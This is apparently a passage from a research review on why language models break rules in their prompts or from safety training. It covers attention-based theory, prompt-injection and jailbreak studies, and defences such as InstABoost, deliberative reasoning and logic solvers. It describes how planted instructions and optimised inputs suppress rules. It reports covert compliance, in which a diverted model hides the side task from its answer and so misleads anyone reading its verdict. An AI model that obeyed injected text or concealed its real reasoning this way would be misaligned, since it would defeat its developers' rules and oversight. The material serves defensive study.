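For these tests, the researchers reduced GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, to one layer and one attention head, and trained it on rows of zeros and ones. Each problem had one starting fact and 32 rules. Six rules led to new conclusions over three steps. The other 26 never applied because each required a proposition that nothing established. The model had to get every entry of the proof state right.

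Models with rows at least 2n numbers wide did so with high accuracy, even at the third step, while narrower ones began to lose accuracy. The size in the theorem is therefore realistic for trained models. Guardieiro and colleagues later measured 99.6% accuracy in the same setting.

This is weaker evidence that the models learned forward chaining, because the six useful rules always formed the same pattern with different propositions. The models could have learned a shortcut, as BERT did.

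Transformers trained on other logic tasks use methods quite unlike the hand-built one. In *A Implies B* (2024), the smallest model to reach 100% accuracy had three layers with three heads each. Each problem contained two separate chains of rules, and the model's second layer told the third which chain the question concerned, so that the third could process it accordingly. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) describes a model that finds paths in trees by working backward from the goal, one level per layer. When a path is longer than the number of layers, the model works out several sections in parallel and joins them. Beyond a certain depth, it uses simple heuristics instead.

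At first, the inputs that broke the hand-built reasoner failed against the trained ones. This was because GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which the hand-built reasoner leaves out. It rescales the numbers in each row and so shrinks very large values. When Xue and colleagues compensated by repeating the important rows, the inputs often made the models lose facts and suppress rules. They counted a success only if the model produced exactly the three proof states the theory predicted, so these were more than random errors.

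When the researchers tried instead to make the models reach unsupported conclusions, the models didn't produce the chosen proof state, however often the added rows were repeated. With more repetitions, the outputs became more alike, whatever rules and facts came first. The added rows seem to have outweighed the original input without controlling the result. Guardieiro and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same thing.

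Xue and colleagues then used an optimisation procedure to look for inputs that would cause each failure. This produced all three, though unsupported conclusions remained the hardest:

| Number of propositions | Lost fact | Suppressed rule | Unsupported conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99% | 100% | 57% |
| 32 | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| 48 | 100% | 100% | 74% |
| 64 | 100% | 100% | 76% |

A trained reasoner can therefore be vulnerable to the third failure, as the theory predicts, even though the input built from the theory doesn't cause it.

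The optimised inputs share some features with the theoretical ones. With 64 propositions, the inputs that erased a fact had an average magnitude of 0.77 at the entries for the targeted facts and 0.11 elsewhere. Those that forced an unsupported conclusion had an average magnitude of 3.89 per entry, nearly 80 times the 0.05 for the genuine rules and facts they had to override. The experiment does not show that a user could produce an input this large with words.

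For suppressed rules, the researchers measured the share of attention that went to the targeted rule. With 64 propositions, it fell from 0.29 to 0.16, and the drop was similar at the other sizes. They interpret this as evidence that the inputs work by drawing attention away from the rule.

That is plausible, but a drop of this size might not be enough alone. In the worked example, halving a rule's share would still leave a contribution of about 1.67, well above the 2/3 needed for its conclusion. The trained models may have had smaller margins, or the inputs may also have cancelled the conclusion. Some of the drop could also come from having more rows to attend to. Adding the same number of harmless rows, matched in size, would show how much.

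### Can words act as negative numbers?

In these experiments, the researchers could put any numbers into the added rows. A chatbot's user can only type text, and the model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, that the user can't directly control.

Xue and colleagues assume that some tokens can act as the negative values in their theory, and describe this as a simplification. The assumption has some basis, since embeddings do contain negative numbers. But a negative number somewhere in an embedding isn't enough to cancel a chatbot's conclusion that it should decline. The added text would have to counteract whatever pattern of activity represents that conclusion inside the model, strongly enough to outweigh the developer's rule.

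Ordinary sentences such as "you don't have a sheep" or "that rule no longer applies" could change a model's output in two ways. They might interfere with its attention, or the model might treat them as new information and reason correctly from a false claim. The output could look the same in both cases. A developer would need to know which one occurred, because teaching a model to distrust users' claims would do little against text that interferes with its attention.

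The small reasoners also receive their rules already divided into conditions and conclusions, so they can't fail by misinterpreting a sentence. They have only one attention head, so a single cancelled total removes a conclusion completely. A full-size model has many heads in each of its dozens of layers. If several heads apply the same rule, text that disrupts one may leave the others working.

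## Do full-size language models break rules in the way the formal model predicts?

Added text can make language models lose facts, skip rules and draw unsupported conclusions, as the formal model predicts. When a language model skips a rule written in its prompt, it also tends to give that rule less attention, though nobody has shown that the reduced attention causes the failure. Rules learned in safety training seem to fail differently. The language model often doesn't recognize that a request meets the rule's condition, whereas the formal model assumes that this step succeeds.

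### Crafting recipes in GPT-2

After their experiments with one-layer reasoners, Xue and colleagues tested a 12-layer GPT-2 on crafting problems written in English. They made three sets of problems, with maximums of one, three and five steps, and trained a separate copy of the model on each set. Every copy was at least 85% accurate. The models answered by writing one step per sentence, for example that they had wool and so could create string, until there was nothing left to make.

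The researchers then looked for added text that would produce each of the three failures, and reported results for 100 samples of each. Under their strict measure, the text succeeded only if the model's answer matched the planned one. For instance, text meant to suppress the rule that turns wool into string had to produce an answer that omitted the string and the fishing rod that depends on it, but still included the stick and the wool. A looser measure required only that the chosen steps be missing.

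| Longest chain | Lost fact, strict | Lost fact, loose | Suppressed rule, strict | Suppressed rule, loose | Unsupported conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | – | – | 29% | 46% | 100% |
| 3 steps | 14% | 37% | 23% | 33% | 100% |
| 5 steps | 21% | 45% | 11% | 21% | 100% |

With samples this small, the difference between 14% and 21% for lost facts could be chance, but the fall from 29% to 11% for suppressed rules is probably real. A longer chain may have more steps that depend on the suppressed rule, and all of them have to disappear too.

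Some of the omissions may be ordinary mistakes, because the models got up to 15% of the problems wrong without any added text. But few ordinary mistakes would match the exact omission the researchers chose in advance.

### Why the order reversed

In the small reasoners, optimised inputs almost always erased the chosen fact or suppressed the chosen rule, and unsupported conclusions were the hardest to cause. In GPT-2, unsupported conclusions were the easiest to cause, and the other two failures usually didn't occur.

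The most likely reason is that the two tests defined success differently. In a small reasoner, an unsupported conclusion counted as a success only if it matched a chosen value for every proposition, three steps in a row. GPT-2 only had to write a chosen false statement, such as a step that turns string into grey dye. Writing a few false words is much easier than matching a complete set of values.

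Losing a fact or suppressing a rule, however, is probably harder in written text. A small reasoner computes all the entries of its next state at once, so an input can change one entry without affecting the others. GPT-2 writes its answer one word at a time with the added text still in the prompt, so text that disrupts one step can easily disrupt others. The two measures support this explanation, since in more than half of the cases where the chosen fact disappeared from the answer, something else also went wrong.

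Words may also be better at adding conclusions than at removing them. In the hand-built reasoner, erasing a fact takes a negative contribution. If words rarely provide one, that could explain the low rates for lost facts. The experiment can't separate these explanations. A fairer comparison would use the same goal for both kinds of model, such as adding one false item while keeping everything else correct.

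GPT-2 is vulnerable to all three failures that the theory describes, but results from the small reasoners poorly predicted which would be easiest to cause.

### Attention to the broken rule

According to the theory, a rule can fail because other text takes attention away from it. Xue and colleagues looked for this in 100 cases where they had successfully suppressed a rule in GPT-2. For each layer, they combined the attention heads into one figure for the attention that went to the rule, with and without the added text. These are the figures for four of the 12 layers:

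| Longest chain | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.06 → 0.04 | 0.95 → 0.30 | 0.95 → 0.32 | 0.57 → 0.28 |
| 3 steps | 0.14 → 0.10 | 1.00 → 0.29 | 0.95 → 0.18 | 0.61 → 0.31 |
| 5 steps | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.88 → 0.08 | 0.97 → 0.08 | 0.36 → 0.17 |

Attention to the rule fell in every layer of all three models, except for one layer where it was already very low and stayed the same. The largest drops, in layers 6 to 8, were much larger than those in the small reasoners.

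However, the comparison includes only attempts in which the added text successfully suppressed the rule. If attention fell just as far in failed attempts, the drop couldn't explain why some attempts worked and others didn't.

The researchers also tested the chat models Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They didn't have the computing power to train these models on crafting problems, so they wrote 15 short examples by hand. In one, the prompt tells the model to answer any question about sweet potatoes by saying it only knows about regular potatoes. The added text was an ordinary English instruction. When it was added, Llama 3 8B's attention to the rule fell in nearly all 32 layers, for example from 0.98 to 0.44 in layer 16 and from 0.85 to 0.31 in layer 21. In layer 4 it barely changed, from 0.11 to 0.10.

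Fifteen examples are enough to show that the pattern can occur in a larger model, but too few to show how often it does. The drop in attention to the rule also has a simpler explanation here. A model that wrongly complied with a request to ignore the rule would probably attend to it less even if nothing had interfered with its attention.

### Can a probe read the proof state?

The theory represents what a model has established as a row of zeros and ones. Xue and colleagues used probes to check whether GPT-2 holds anything similar. They fitted the probes to the activations at the last token, after the model had written out its steps, to predict which items were craftable. They used 48 probes, one for each combination of the 12 layers and four problem sizes (32, 64, 128 and 256 possible items).

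The probes recovered the final proof state accurately. Their accuracy was higher on deeper layers and fell as the number of items grew. The researchers tested the probes on problems that weren't used to fit them, so the results don't come from memorised examples. When the prompt contained text designed to cause a failure, the probes tended to find the false state that the text was meant to produce and had trouble recovering the correct one.

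This is reasonable evidence that a language model can represent facts in a form like the one in the theory, but weaker evidence that it reasons with them in that form. The researchers applied the probe after the model had written down what it could make, so the activations may only contain a summary of that answer. The same applies to the false states, since a model that has just written a false conclusion will probably represent it. A stronger test would be to read the state before the model writes the next step, change it, and see whether the next step changes to match.

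### Attention in other studies

Several other groups have found that attention shifts when a model breaks a rule or follows the wrong instruction. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) studied prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in material a model is supposed to process. They gave a model a task, such as correcting the grammar of a text, and sometimes included a second instruction in the text. They measured how much attention went from the last token of the prompt, where the model begins its answer, to the original task.

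The planted instruction reduced this attention, but only in some heads. To find them, the researchers compared attention scores on 30 generated sentences with and without a simple planted instruction, and kept only the heads whose two sets of scores were very far apart. In Llama 3 8B, about three of the 1,024 heads (0.3%) met this condition.

Attention in these few heads was enough to detect planted instructions in two public datasets. The detection score, AUROC, is the chance that a random clean input gets more attention on the original task than a random input with a planted instruction. Guessing would give 0.5. Five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters scored between 0.97 and 1.00. On one dataset, Llama 3 8B scored 0.986 with the selected heads and 0.821 with all its heads.

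Having many heads may not protect a large model if only a few of them connect the answer to the original task, since disrupting those few might be enough to make the model ignore that task. But Hung and colleagues selected the heads because their attention shifted, and didn't test whether the model needs them to follow an instruction.

Near-perfect detection also does not show that attention predicts obedience, because the datasets separate inputs by whether they contain a planted instruction, which a model may ignore. In a more relevant comparison of several types of injection, the types that succeeded more often also left less attention on the original task.

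Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, studied jailbreaks in four open models with 100 harmful requests. They measured attention to the request itself:

attention rate = attention to the request with added text / attention to the request alone

In Gemma 2 9B, the median rate across all layers and heads was about 0.8 with the first version of the added text and 0.3 with the final version. Both versions were the same length, so length alone can't explain the further drop. The other three models showed the same pattern. For three kinds of jailbreak, Hu and colleagues also blanked out different amounts of the added text. When they left more of it in place, the jailbreaks worked more often and attention to the request was lower.

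These results fit the theory less directly than they seem to. The rule against helping came from safety training and wasn't in the prompt, so the researchers couldn't measure attention to it. In the earlier refusal example, the request is the evidence for K, "the user asks about the dangerous subject". A model that attends too little to the request may never establish K. The refusal rule then fails to apply because one of its conditions was never met, not because the rule was suppressed. A successful jailbreak produces an answer on the right subject, so the model must still read the request at some point, but the researchers measured attention only just before the first word of the answer.

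### Is lower attention the cause?

If text simply competed for attention, a protective instruction should work better the more attention it gets. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, report a case that doesn't fit. They studied language models that grade students' answers, where a student can plant an instruction asking for a higher mark. In Qwen3 4B, a small open model, the planted text received more attention than the grading criteria. The researchers then tried three protective instructions and measured average attention over all layers and heads:

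| Protective instruction | Attention it received | Reduction in attention to the planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the student's answer only as data | 0.0733 | 54.5% |
| Check the answer for manipulation | 0.0712 | about 28% |
| Keep to a final constraint on grading | about 0.090 | about 32% |

The third instruction received the most attention but was much less effective than the first. Li and colleagues suggest that position and wording explain this. The first instruction came before the student's answer, and the other two came after it. In this kind of model, each word can draw only on earlier words, so a later instruction can't change how the model first processes the planted text.

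This was a case study of three instructions in one small model. It also measured protection by attention to the planted text, so it doesn't show which instruction led to the fairest marks. But it shows that the attention an instruction receives is an unreliable sign of its effect.

A drop in attention could accompany a broken rule without causing it, for several reasons. One is that attention is only part of a row's influence. In the hand-built reasoner, a row with a small share of attention can outweigh a row with a larger share if its numbers are large enough. The measurements above cover only the shares.

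The drop in attention to the rule could also be a result of the failure. A layer's attention depends on what the earlier layers have computed. If an early layer has treated the user's text as a replacement for the rule, later layers may attend less to the rule because the model is no longer using it. The large drops in GPT-2's middle layers are consistent with both this explanation and the theory.

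Alternatively, the added text could draw attention away from a rule and separately cancel its conclusion. Attention to the rule would then fall whenever the model broke it, but restoring that attention wouldn't make the model follow the rule.

To tell these apart, researchers have to change attention directly without changing the text. If restoring the rule's normal share of attention makes the model apply it again, the loss was necessary for the failure. If lowering that share in a clean prompt makes the model skip the rule, the loss is sufficient.

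Hu and colleagues do change attention directly, by concentrating it on fewer words of the user's prompt, but they give two opposite reasons why this might stop a jailbreak. Attention might concentrate on the harmful request, which would trigger a refusal, or on the surrounding text, so that the model fails to take in the request. If the method could work either way, its success wouldn't show that the jailbreak had worked by drawing attention away from the request. Xue and colleagues call the connection between their theory and large models "only correlational".

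### Rules learned in safety training

Xue and colleagues leave out rules that a model has learned in safety training. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied such rules with an artificial language, which let them control exactly what counted as unsafe.

Each input in this language combines tasks with an object. An object is a string of symbols produced by a random grammar, and a task replaces each symbol with another according to a fixed table. Whether an input is unsafe depends on the combination. In ordinary language, for example, designing a bicycle and describing the history of bombs are both acceptable, but designing a bomb is not. The safety rule resembles a Horn rule with two conditions, one about the task and one about the object, and "refuse" as its conclusion. The model has to learn this rule from examples alone.

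The researchers first trained a small transformer to carry out all the tasks. They then taught it to answer unsafe inputs with a single symbol that stands for a refusal, using three methods:

- In supervised training, the model imitates the preferred answers.
- In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers.
- In unlearning, training makes the preferred answer more likely and the unwanted answer less likely.

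All three methods separated safe and unsafe inputs inside the model. To measure this, Jain and colleagues averaged the activations for each group and calculated, for each input:

τ = distance from the unsafe average − distance from the safe average

An input that is 5 units from the unsafe average and 2 from the safe one has a τ of 3, so it lies on the safe side. A negative τ means the input lies on the unsafe side. The safe and unsafe groups were furthest apart in the deeper layers, and the more effective training methods separated them more.

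Jain and colleagues also looked at how safety training had changed the weights. The change strongly affected how the model processed unsafe inputs and had almost no effect on how it processed safe ones. It pushed the activations in directions that the original weights hardly used. Safety training had therefore left most of the model's processing unchanged and added a small correction for unsafe inputs.

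Next, the researchers tested artificial versions of jailbreaks. Some combined safe and unsafe elements, some expressed a familiar task in symbols that the safety training had left out, and others used optimised numbers, as in the experiments on small reasoners. Against one version of the model trained on preference pairs, the most effective kind succeeded 97.2% of the time and the least effective 31.5%. The correction barely responded to successful jailbreaks. Their activations were much like those of safe inputs, and the resemblance was closer for the more effective kinds.

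Part of this resemblance follows from the design, because an input that includes a safe element will look somewhat safe. This doesn't apply to the unfamiliar symbols, which were only a new way to express a task the model had learned to refuse.

Jain and colleagues also went beyond correlation by changing the weights themselves:

new weights = weights before safety training + α × change from safety training

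With α = 0 this is the original model, and with α = 1 the safety-trained one. As α rose, the two groups of inputs moved further apart, and the model's behaviour changed mainly on unsafe inputs. Values above 1, which exaggerate the correction, made the model from supervised training more resistant to jailbreaks, while it still did well on safe inputs. This is better evidence of a cause than the attention studies provide, because the researchers changed the suspected mechanism and the refusals changed with it.

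To see whether the results held for real models, the researchers compared Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with their chat versions on 500 safe and unsafe instructions in English. Safe and unsafe instructions formed separate groups in these models too. But the chat versions had also learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so safety training may not explain the whole difference between them and the original models. The main analysis of jailbreaks used the artificial language, in which every input is a short combination of known parts.

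In the formal model's terms, these jailbreaks seem to work before the refusal rule applies. The language model treats the input as safe, so the rule isn't triggered. One could call this a suppressed rule if the language model had an earlier rule, "if this task and this object, then unsafe". But the experiment doesn't show that the language model represents the task and the object as separate facts and then combines them. It may judge the input as a whole, by its resemblance to training examples.

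### Logical notation and the names in it

Language models have sometimes failed to refuse requests written in logical notation that they would have refused in plain language. This might suggest that logical form itself gets past safety training, perhaps because the training examples contained little of it.

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested that idea in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, in ten languages. They replaced the names of predicates, such as "Likes" in the formula Likes(x, y), with synonyms and kept the logical structure the same. In most cases, the share of unsafe answers changed considerably. They conclude that something other than logical form can influence whether such requests succeed.

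A program that applies rules would treat both versions of a formula alike, because a predicate's name doesn't affect the inference. In tests by Rabern and colleagues, language models also judged arguments about equally well in English and in invented words. Refusals seem to depend more on word choice. A possible explanation is that a safety-trained model recognises a harmful request partly by its similarity to requests it has learned to refuse, so even a close synonym could make a request look less familiar. Atil and colleagues didn't examine the models' activations, so their result is compatible with this explanation but doesn't confirm it. A direct test would be to measure where each version of a formula falls between the safe and unsafe groups, as Jain and colleagues did for their artificial inputs.

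## What makes a model harder to turn from its rules?

Researchers have tried giving the developer's instructions more of the model's attention, having the model reason about its rules before it answers, and applying the rules in a separate program. Each approach has helped in some tests. Extra attention strengthens any instruction, including a harmful one, and too much makes the model neglect the user's request. Reasoning about the rules seems to help some models, but an unrelated puzzle in the user's message can distract the model from them. A separate program applies its rules exactly, but it usually depends on a language model to translate ordinary language into facts, and the model can make mistakes.

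### Giving the instruction more attention

In the hand-built reasoner, added text draws attention away from the rules. Guardieiro and colleagues' method, InstABoost (Instruction Attention Boosting), shifts attention towards the developer's instruction. It adds a constant B to the attention score of every part of the instruction, in every head and layer, which multiplies the instruction's weight in the softmax formula by e^B.

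Suppose that m of the developer's rules apply at some step, and so do k competing rows, which include the user's text and the record of earlier steps. Without the boost, all m + k rows get equal shares. With it, the shares are:

share of each instruction rule = e^B / (m·e^B + k)

share of each competing row = 1 / (m·e^B + k)

To erase a fact or force an unsupported conclusion, the numbers in the added text must therefore grow by this factor:

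(m·e^B + k) / (m + k)

With one instruction rule, three competing rows and B = 2, the factor is (7.39 + 3) / 4, or about 2.6. This table works through the example with μ = 10, the value used for the hand-built reasoner earlier:

| | No boost | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the instruction rule | 25% | 71% |
| Attention to each competing row | 25% | 9.6% |
| Size of number needed to erase a fact | 0.27 | 0.69 |
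| Size of number needed to cancel the rule's conclusion | 0.87 | 7.04 |

Cancelling the rule's conclusion becomes about eight times as hard, because the boost also enlarges the contribution that the added text has to cancel.

The protection weakens as more rows compete. With 30 competing rows instead of three, the factor is only about 1.2. The reasoner adds a row to its own input at every step, so the protection also weakens over a long chain of inference. The boost applies equally to all the developer's rules, so it doesn't help when two of them conflict, or when so many apply at once that each gets only a small share.

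### When the boost is too strong

The user's message is one of the competing rows, and the model usually has to use it to answer well. For example, if the shoe shop tells its chatbot to answer in French and a customer asks when the shop opens, a good answer depends on both the instruction and the question.

In the formal model, a conclusion that rests only on the customer's message receives a contribution of μ / (m·e^B + k). With the numbers above, this is 0.96 at B = 2, which the reasoner rounds to 1, and 0.17 at B = 4, which it rounds to 0. At B = 4, the chatbot would therefore still reply in French but ignore the customer's question.

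B also has to stay below λ, the penalty for a missing condition. Otherwise, when none of the shop's rules apply, one of them could still get as much attention as the customer's question, and the chatbot might decline to answer a question about shoes.

Guardieiro and colleagues found this kind of failure in SpotLight, an earlier method that guarantees the instruction a minimum share of attention. They asked Llama 3 8B to define art and instructed it to sound sad. With a high minimum share, the model expressed deep sadness but did not define art. With InstABoost at e^B = 19, close to the highest value tested, the answer was still about art, though less fluent than at a lower setting.

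### Tests of the boost

The researchers first tried InstABoost on the small trained reasoner from the earlier experiments. As the boost B increased, it took more copies of the added rows to make the model lose facts or suppress rules. The rows meant to force an unsupported conclusion still only made the outputs more alike, and the boost slowed this effect too. On inputs without added rows, accuracy fell only from 99.6% with no boost to 99.3% at B = 2.5.

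This experiment is better evidence about causes than the measurements of attention in full-size models, because the researchers changed the attention and kept the text the same. But they tested the inputs built from the theory, not the optimised ones that had worked best against the same kind of model. An attacker who knew about the boost could also optimise inputs against it.

They then tested Llama 3 8B on 15 tasks. These are the average success rates for 13 of them:

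| Type of task | Number of tasks | Instruction alone | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing an emotion | 6 | 69.3% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Answering as if seeking power or wealth | 4 | 86.0% | 79.0% | 92.5% |
| Completing a text without toxic language | 1 | 64.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Answering factual questions | 2 | 62.5% | 58.0% | 62.5% |

InstABoost helped when the instruction asked for a tone or an attitude. It made no difference on factual questions, presumably because attention can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

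The other two tasks tested jailbreaking rather than resistance to it. The boosted instruction told the model to comply with harmful requests, and the researchers counted compliance as success. The method strengthens whichever instruction a developer chooses to boost.

The method has practical limits for developers. It requires access to the model's attention, which companies that sell closed models don't provide. The rule must also be in the prompt, because a rule learned in safety training has no words to boost. Guardieiro and colleagues note that their instructions were simple and that longer or more abstract ones may not work as well. In the case study of automatic grading, the protective instruction that received the most attention was not the most effective. A direct test would be to boost a rule such as the shoe shop's and count how often users could still get the model to break it.

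### Reasoning about the rules first

Another approach is to have the model work out which rules apply before it answers. The shop's chatbot might write in its chain of thought that a question is about tax, that tax is unrelated to shoes, and that it should therefore decline. This puts the rule's condition into the text as an explicit fact and gives the model a chance to detect a conflict between a customer's instruction and the shop's.

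In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to recall and apply the relevant ones before answering. OpenAI used the method for its o-series reasoning models and reported that they resisted jailbreaks better while refusing fewer harmless requests.

In January 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that two of these models, o1-preview and o1-mini, also resisted many attacks better when they had more computing time to reason. In many cases, the attack's success rate approached zero, although the researchers had not trained the models against those attacks. They also found important exceptions, some of which are to be expected, since thinking for longer doesn't make a vague rule more precise.

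The tests described earlier give mixed evidence on whether reasoning helps a model keep to its rules. The reasoning model o3-mini kept to rules from real system prompts more often than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length. But DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, did far worse than GPT-4o on the system-prompt version of RuLES.

Long reasoning is therefore not enough to keep a model to its rules, and the kinds of problems it has learned to reason about probably matter more. Rewards for correct answers can make a model very good at mathematics without giving it any practice in deciding whether to follow a developer or a user when their instructions conflict.

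### Puzzles that divert reasoning models

A chain of thought also gives a user something new to interfere with. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, tested this on six reasoning models. They put the real task in the system prompt and added an unrelated problem to the user's message, along with an instruction that conflicted with the real task. The problems covered competition mathematics, programming, bracket matching, simple arithmetic and ZebraLogic's logic-grid puzzles. For comparison, they averaged the results of four types of injected command that included no problem to solve.

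The table gives accuracy on two of the five tests, general knowledge (MMLU-Redux) and the use of software tools (BFCL V3):

| Model | Knowledge, nothing added | Knowledge, logic puzzle | Knowledge, plain command | Tools, nothing added | Tools, logic puzzle | Tools, plain command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.0% | 84.9% | 88.9% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 53.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89.2% | under 1% | under 1% | 49.8% | 19.6% | 46.2% |
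| DeepSeek-Llama 8B | 63.2% | 31.7% | 50.4% | 32.9% | 20.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.3% | 8.6% | 15.3% | 56.4% | 34.5% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.0% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 55.6% | 38.6% | 55.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 74.9% | 15.1% | 13.1% | 28.0% | 21.0% | 21.9% |

On the knowledge questions, a plain command did about as much damage as a puzzle in most of the models, so the puzzle can't be the main cause there. These models were bad at telling which instruction had priority.

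The results on tool use are better evidence that a puzzle can divert a model's reasoning. Plain commands barely affected most of the models, while logic puzzles lowered DeepSeek R1's score by 30 percentage points and the two Qwen models' scores by 17 and 22. Plain commands also had a smaller effect than programming problems on IFEval, a test of following instructions about format and wording. They reduced R1's accuracy from 88.0% to 47.7%, while programming problems reduced it to 8.1%.

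Harder problems were not consistently more distracting. On the knowledge questions, R1 also fell below 1% when the added problem was simple arithmetic.

These findings don't show that reasoning makes a model easier to divert. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Qwen models can answer with or without extended reasoning, but the main comparison tested them only with it. Running the same attacks with reasoning switched off would show whether it does. Claude's losses were small, so a model can reason at length and still keep to its task. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

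The study includes one comparison meant to isolate the effect of training. It used two versions of OLMo 2 7B, only one of which had gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this training made the model more accurate on ordinary questions but easier to distract. In their table, however, the model with the extra training scored slightly lower without distractions and higher with every kind of distraction, for example 9.66% against 0.68% on knowledge questions with added arithmetic. Swapping the column labels would make the table match the text, so the columns are probably mislabelled. Until someone confirms that, the comparison is weak evidence for either conclusion.

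### When the answer hides the diversion

Distracted models often worked on the added task in their chain of thought but left it out of the final answer. Zhang and colleagues call this covert compliance. Another language model classified 75% of DeepSeek R1's distracted responses and 30% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's this way.

In one scenario, a model judges which of two answers is better, and one answer contains a mathematics problem with a request for a higher score. If the model complies covertly, its verdict looks like an ordinary judgement of quality, so anyone who reads only the verdict will miss the manipulation. The chain of thought may reveal it, which gives developers a reason to monitor the reasoning as well as the answer.

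### Training models to ignore side tasks

Zhang and colleagues also tested a defence. They added side tasks to ordinary prompts, had several models respond, and used a judge model and human reviewers to pick out correct responses that ignored the side task. This produced about 5,100 examples to imitate and 1,500 pairs of better and worse responses. The results for Qwen3 8B were:

| Test | No side task, before training | Side task, before training | Side task, after pairs only | Side task, after imitation only | Side task, after both |
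|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 84.0% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 55.8% | 57.8% |
| Mathematics | 94.4% | 28.3% | 27.7% | 75.5% | 76.0% |
| Format and wording | 85.0% | 37.1% | 35.4% | 46.0% | 46.8% |
| Use of tools | 55.6% | 31.5% | 31.5% | 51.2% | 51.1% |
| Judging answers | 71.2% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 54.1% | 57.3% |

The training recovered much of the lost accuracy, but less on instructions about format and wording. Gains also varied between models. Phi-4-reasoning-mini gained 48 points on general knowledge but only 13 on judging answers.

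Imitation produced nearly all of the improvement in the study by Zhang and colleagues, whereas in the study by Mu and colleagues it made Llama 3.1 8B easier to distract, and training on pairs made the model harder to distract. The examples may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues' imitation examples contained side tasks, so they demonstrated the exact skill that the test required, and there were over three times as many of them as pairs.

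The training and test prompts contained the same five kinds of side task, so the model may have learned to recognise competition problems and logic puzzles in odd places, which wouldn't help against a new kind of side task. It would also be useful to know whether the trained model now ignores legitimate requests, since a customer may well ask for two unrelated things in one message.

### Applying the rules outside the model

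A developer can also take the rules away from the language model and give them to a program that only does logic. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, do this in four steps:

1. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7 in their experiments, translates the written policy into a logic program and lists the facts that the program will need. This happens once.
2. For each question, another language model fills in those facts. It sees the list but not the policy.
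3. A solver called Clingo works out what follows from the facts and rules.
4. A short program turns the result into an answer, such as a fee in dollars.

Unlike Horn rules, this kind of logic can express exceptions.

In the shoe shop, the language model would report only whether a question concerns the shop's products. If the question doesn't, the solver concludes "decline". A customer can't add a rule by writing "if I ask about taxes, answer", because the solver takes its rules only from the shop. Text in the message can't suppress a rule or draw attention away from it, but it can still mislead the language model that fills in the facts, for example into reporting that a tax question is about shoes.

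Nair and colleagues tested the method on RuleArena's three kinds of problem and on messages that might break a workplace policy. Here are the largest and the smallest of their four models:

| Task | GPT-OSS 120B, policy in prompt | GPT-OSS 120B, with solver | Granite 4.1 8B, policy in prompt | Granite 4.1 8B, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage fees | 38% | 100% | 1% | 61% |
| Income tax | 7% | 31% | 0% | 31% |
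| Basketball transactions | 25% | 48% | 32% | 36% |
| Workplace messages | 95% | 96% | 96% | 93% |

They also reworded every question in six ways, including frustrated, wordy and misleading versions. GPT-OSS 120B answered 98% of the reworded baggage questions correctly with the solver and 27% without it. The method also reduced the tokens used for a baggage question from about 11,700 to about 1,200, since the model no longer had to read the whole policy for each question.

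The comparison probably overstates the solver's advantage. When the models had the policy in the prompt, their recorded responses on the three RuleArena tasks averaged between 28 and 63 tokens, which is too short for much written calculation. The best current models that can run code do much better on other tax problems, as GPT-6.1 Sol did in RuleTrek.

### Exact proofs from wrong facts

The models' tax scores were probably limited by how the rules were translated into a logic program. All four models scored 31%, and their scores were also identical at each of the three difficulty levels (58%, 28% and 7%). If the models had filled in the facts badly, their scores should have differed, as they did on baggage fees, so something they shared must have limited them. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic translation doesn't guarantee complete coverage of a policy and that some of their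 programs have known gaps.

The models were also graded against the same answer key. Xiao and Cai found an error in RuleArena's tax key that affected 27 of the 300 answers, so even an uncorrected key could explain at most nine percentage points of the error rate. For most of the wrong answers, the solver probably reasoned correctly from an incomplete set of tax rules.

A model can also get the facts wrong. Granite 4.1 8B recorded a flight from Wuhan to Portland as a US route, so the solver applied domestic baggage fees. In a tax problem, the model copied $29,314 as $29,114, and the final result was off by $1,956. It also reacted to keywords in a reminder that vaping before meetings breaks company policy, and the system labelled the message unsafe even though it forbids the behaviour.

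The solver made little difference for the workplace messages. One rule, for example, forbids working under the influence of drugs or alcohol. Once a model has decided whether a message describes someone doing that, it has almost nothing left to infer. Many safety rules are like this, so a solver offers little advantage over a model that is already following the rule.

The advantage of using a solver could be larger under attack, because a user who can get a model to ignore a rule can't do the same to a solver. Nair and colleagues didn't test this, since their rewordings kept the meaning of each question and included no jailbreaks. The obvious next experiment is to try jailbreaks on the model that fills in the facts.

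Developers can reduce the translation problem by writing more precise rules. *PolicyGuard* (2026) checks contracts against a company's policies, using a language model to find the relevant facts and a solver to apply the rule. Making the policy more explicit raised accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%, a gain the study distinguishes from the effect of the solver. Some of the benefit of translating a policy into logic may therefore come from having to decide what the policy means.

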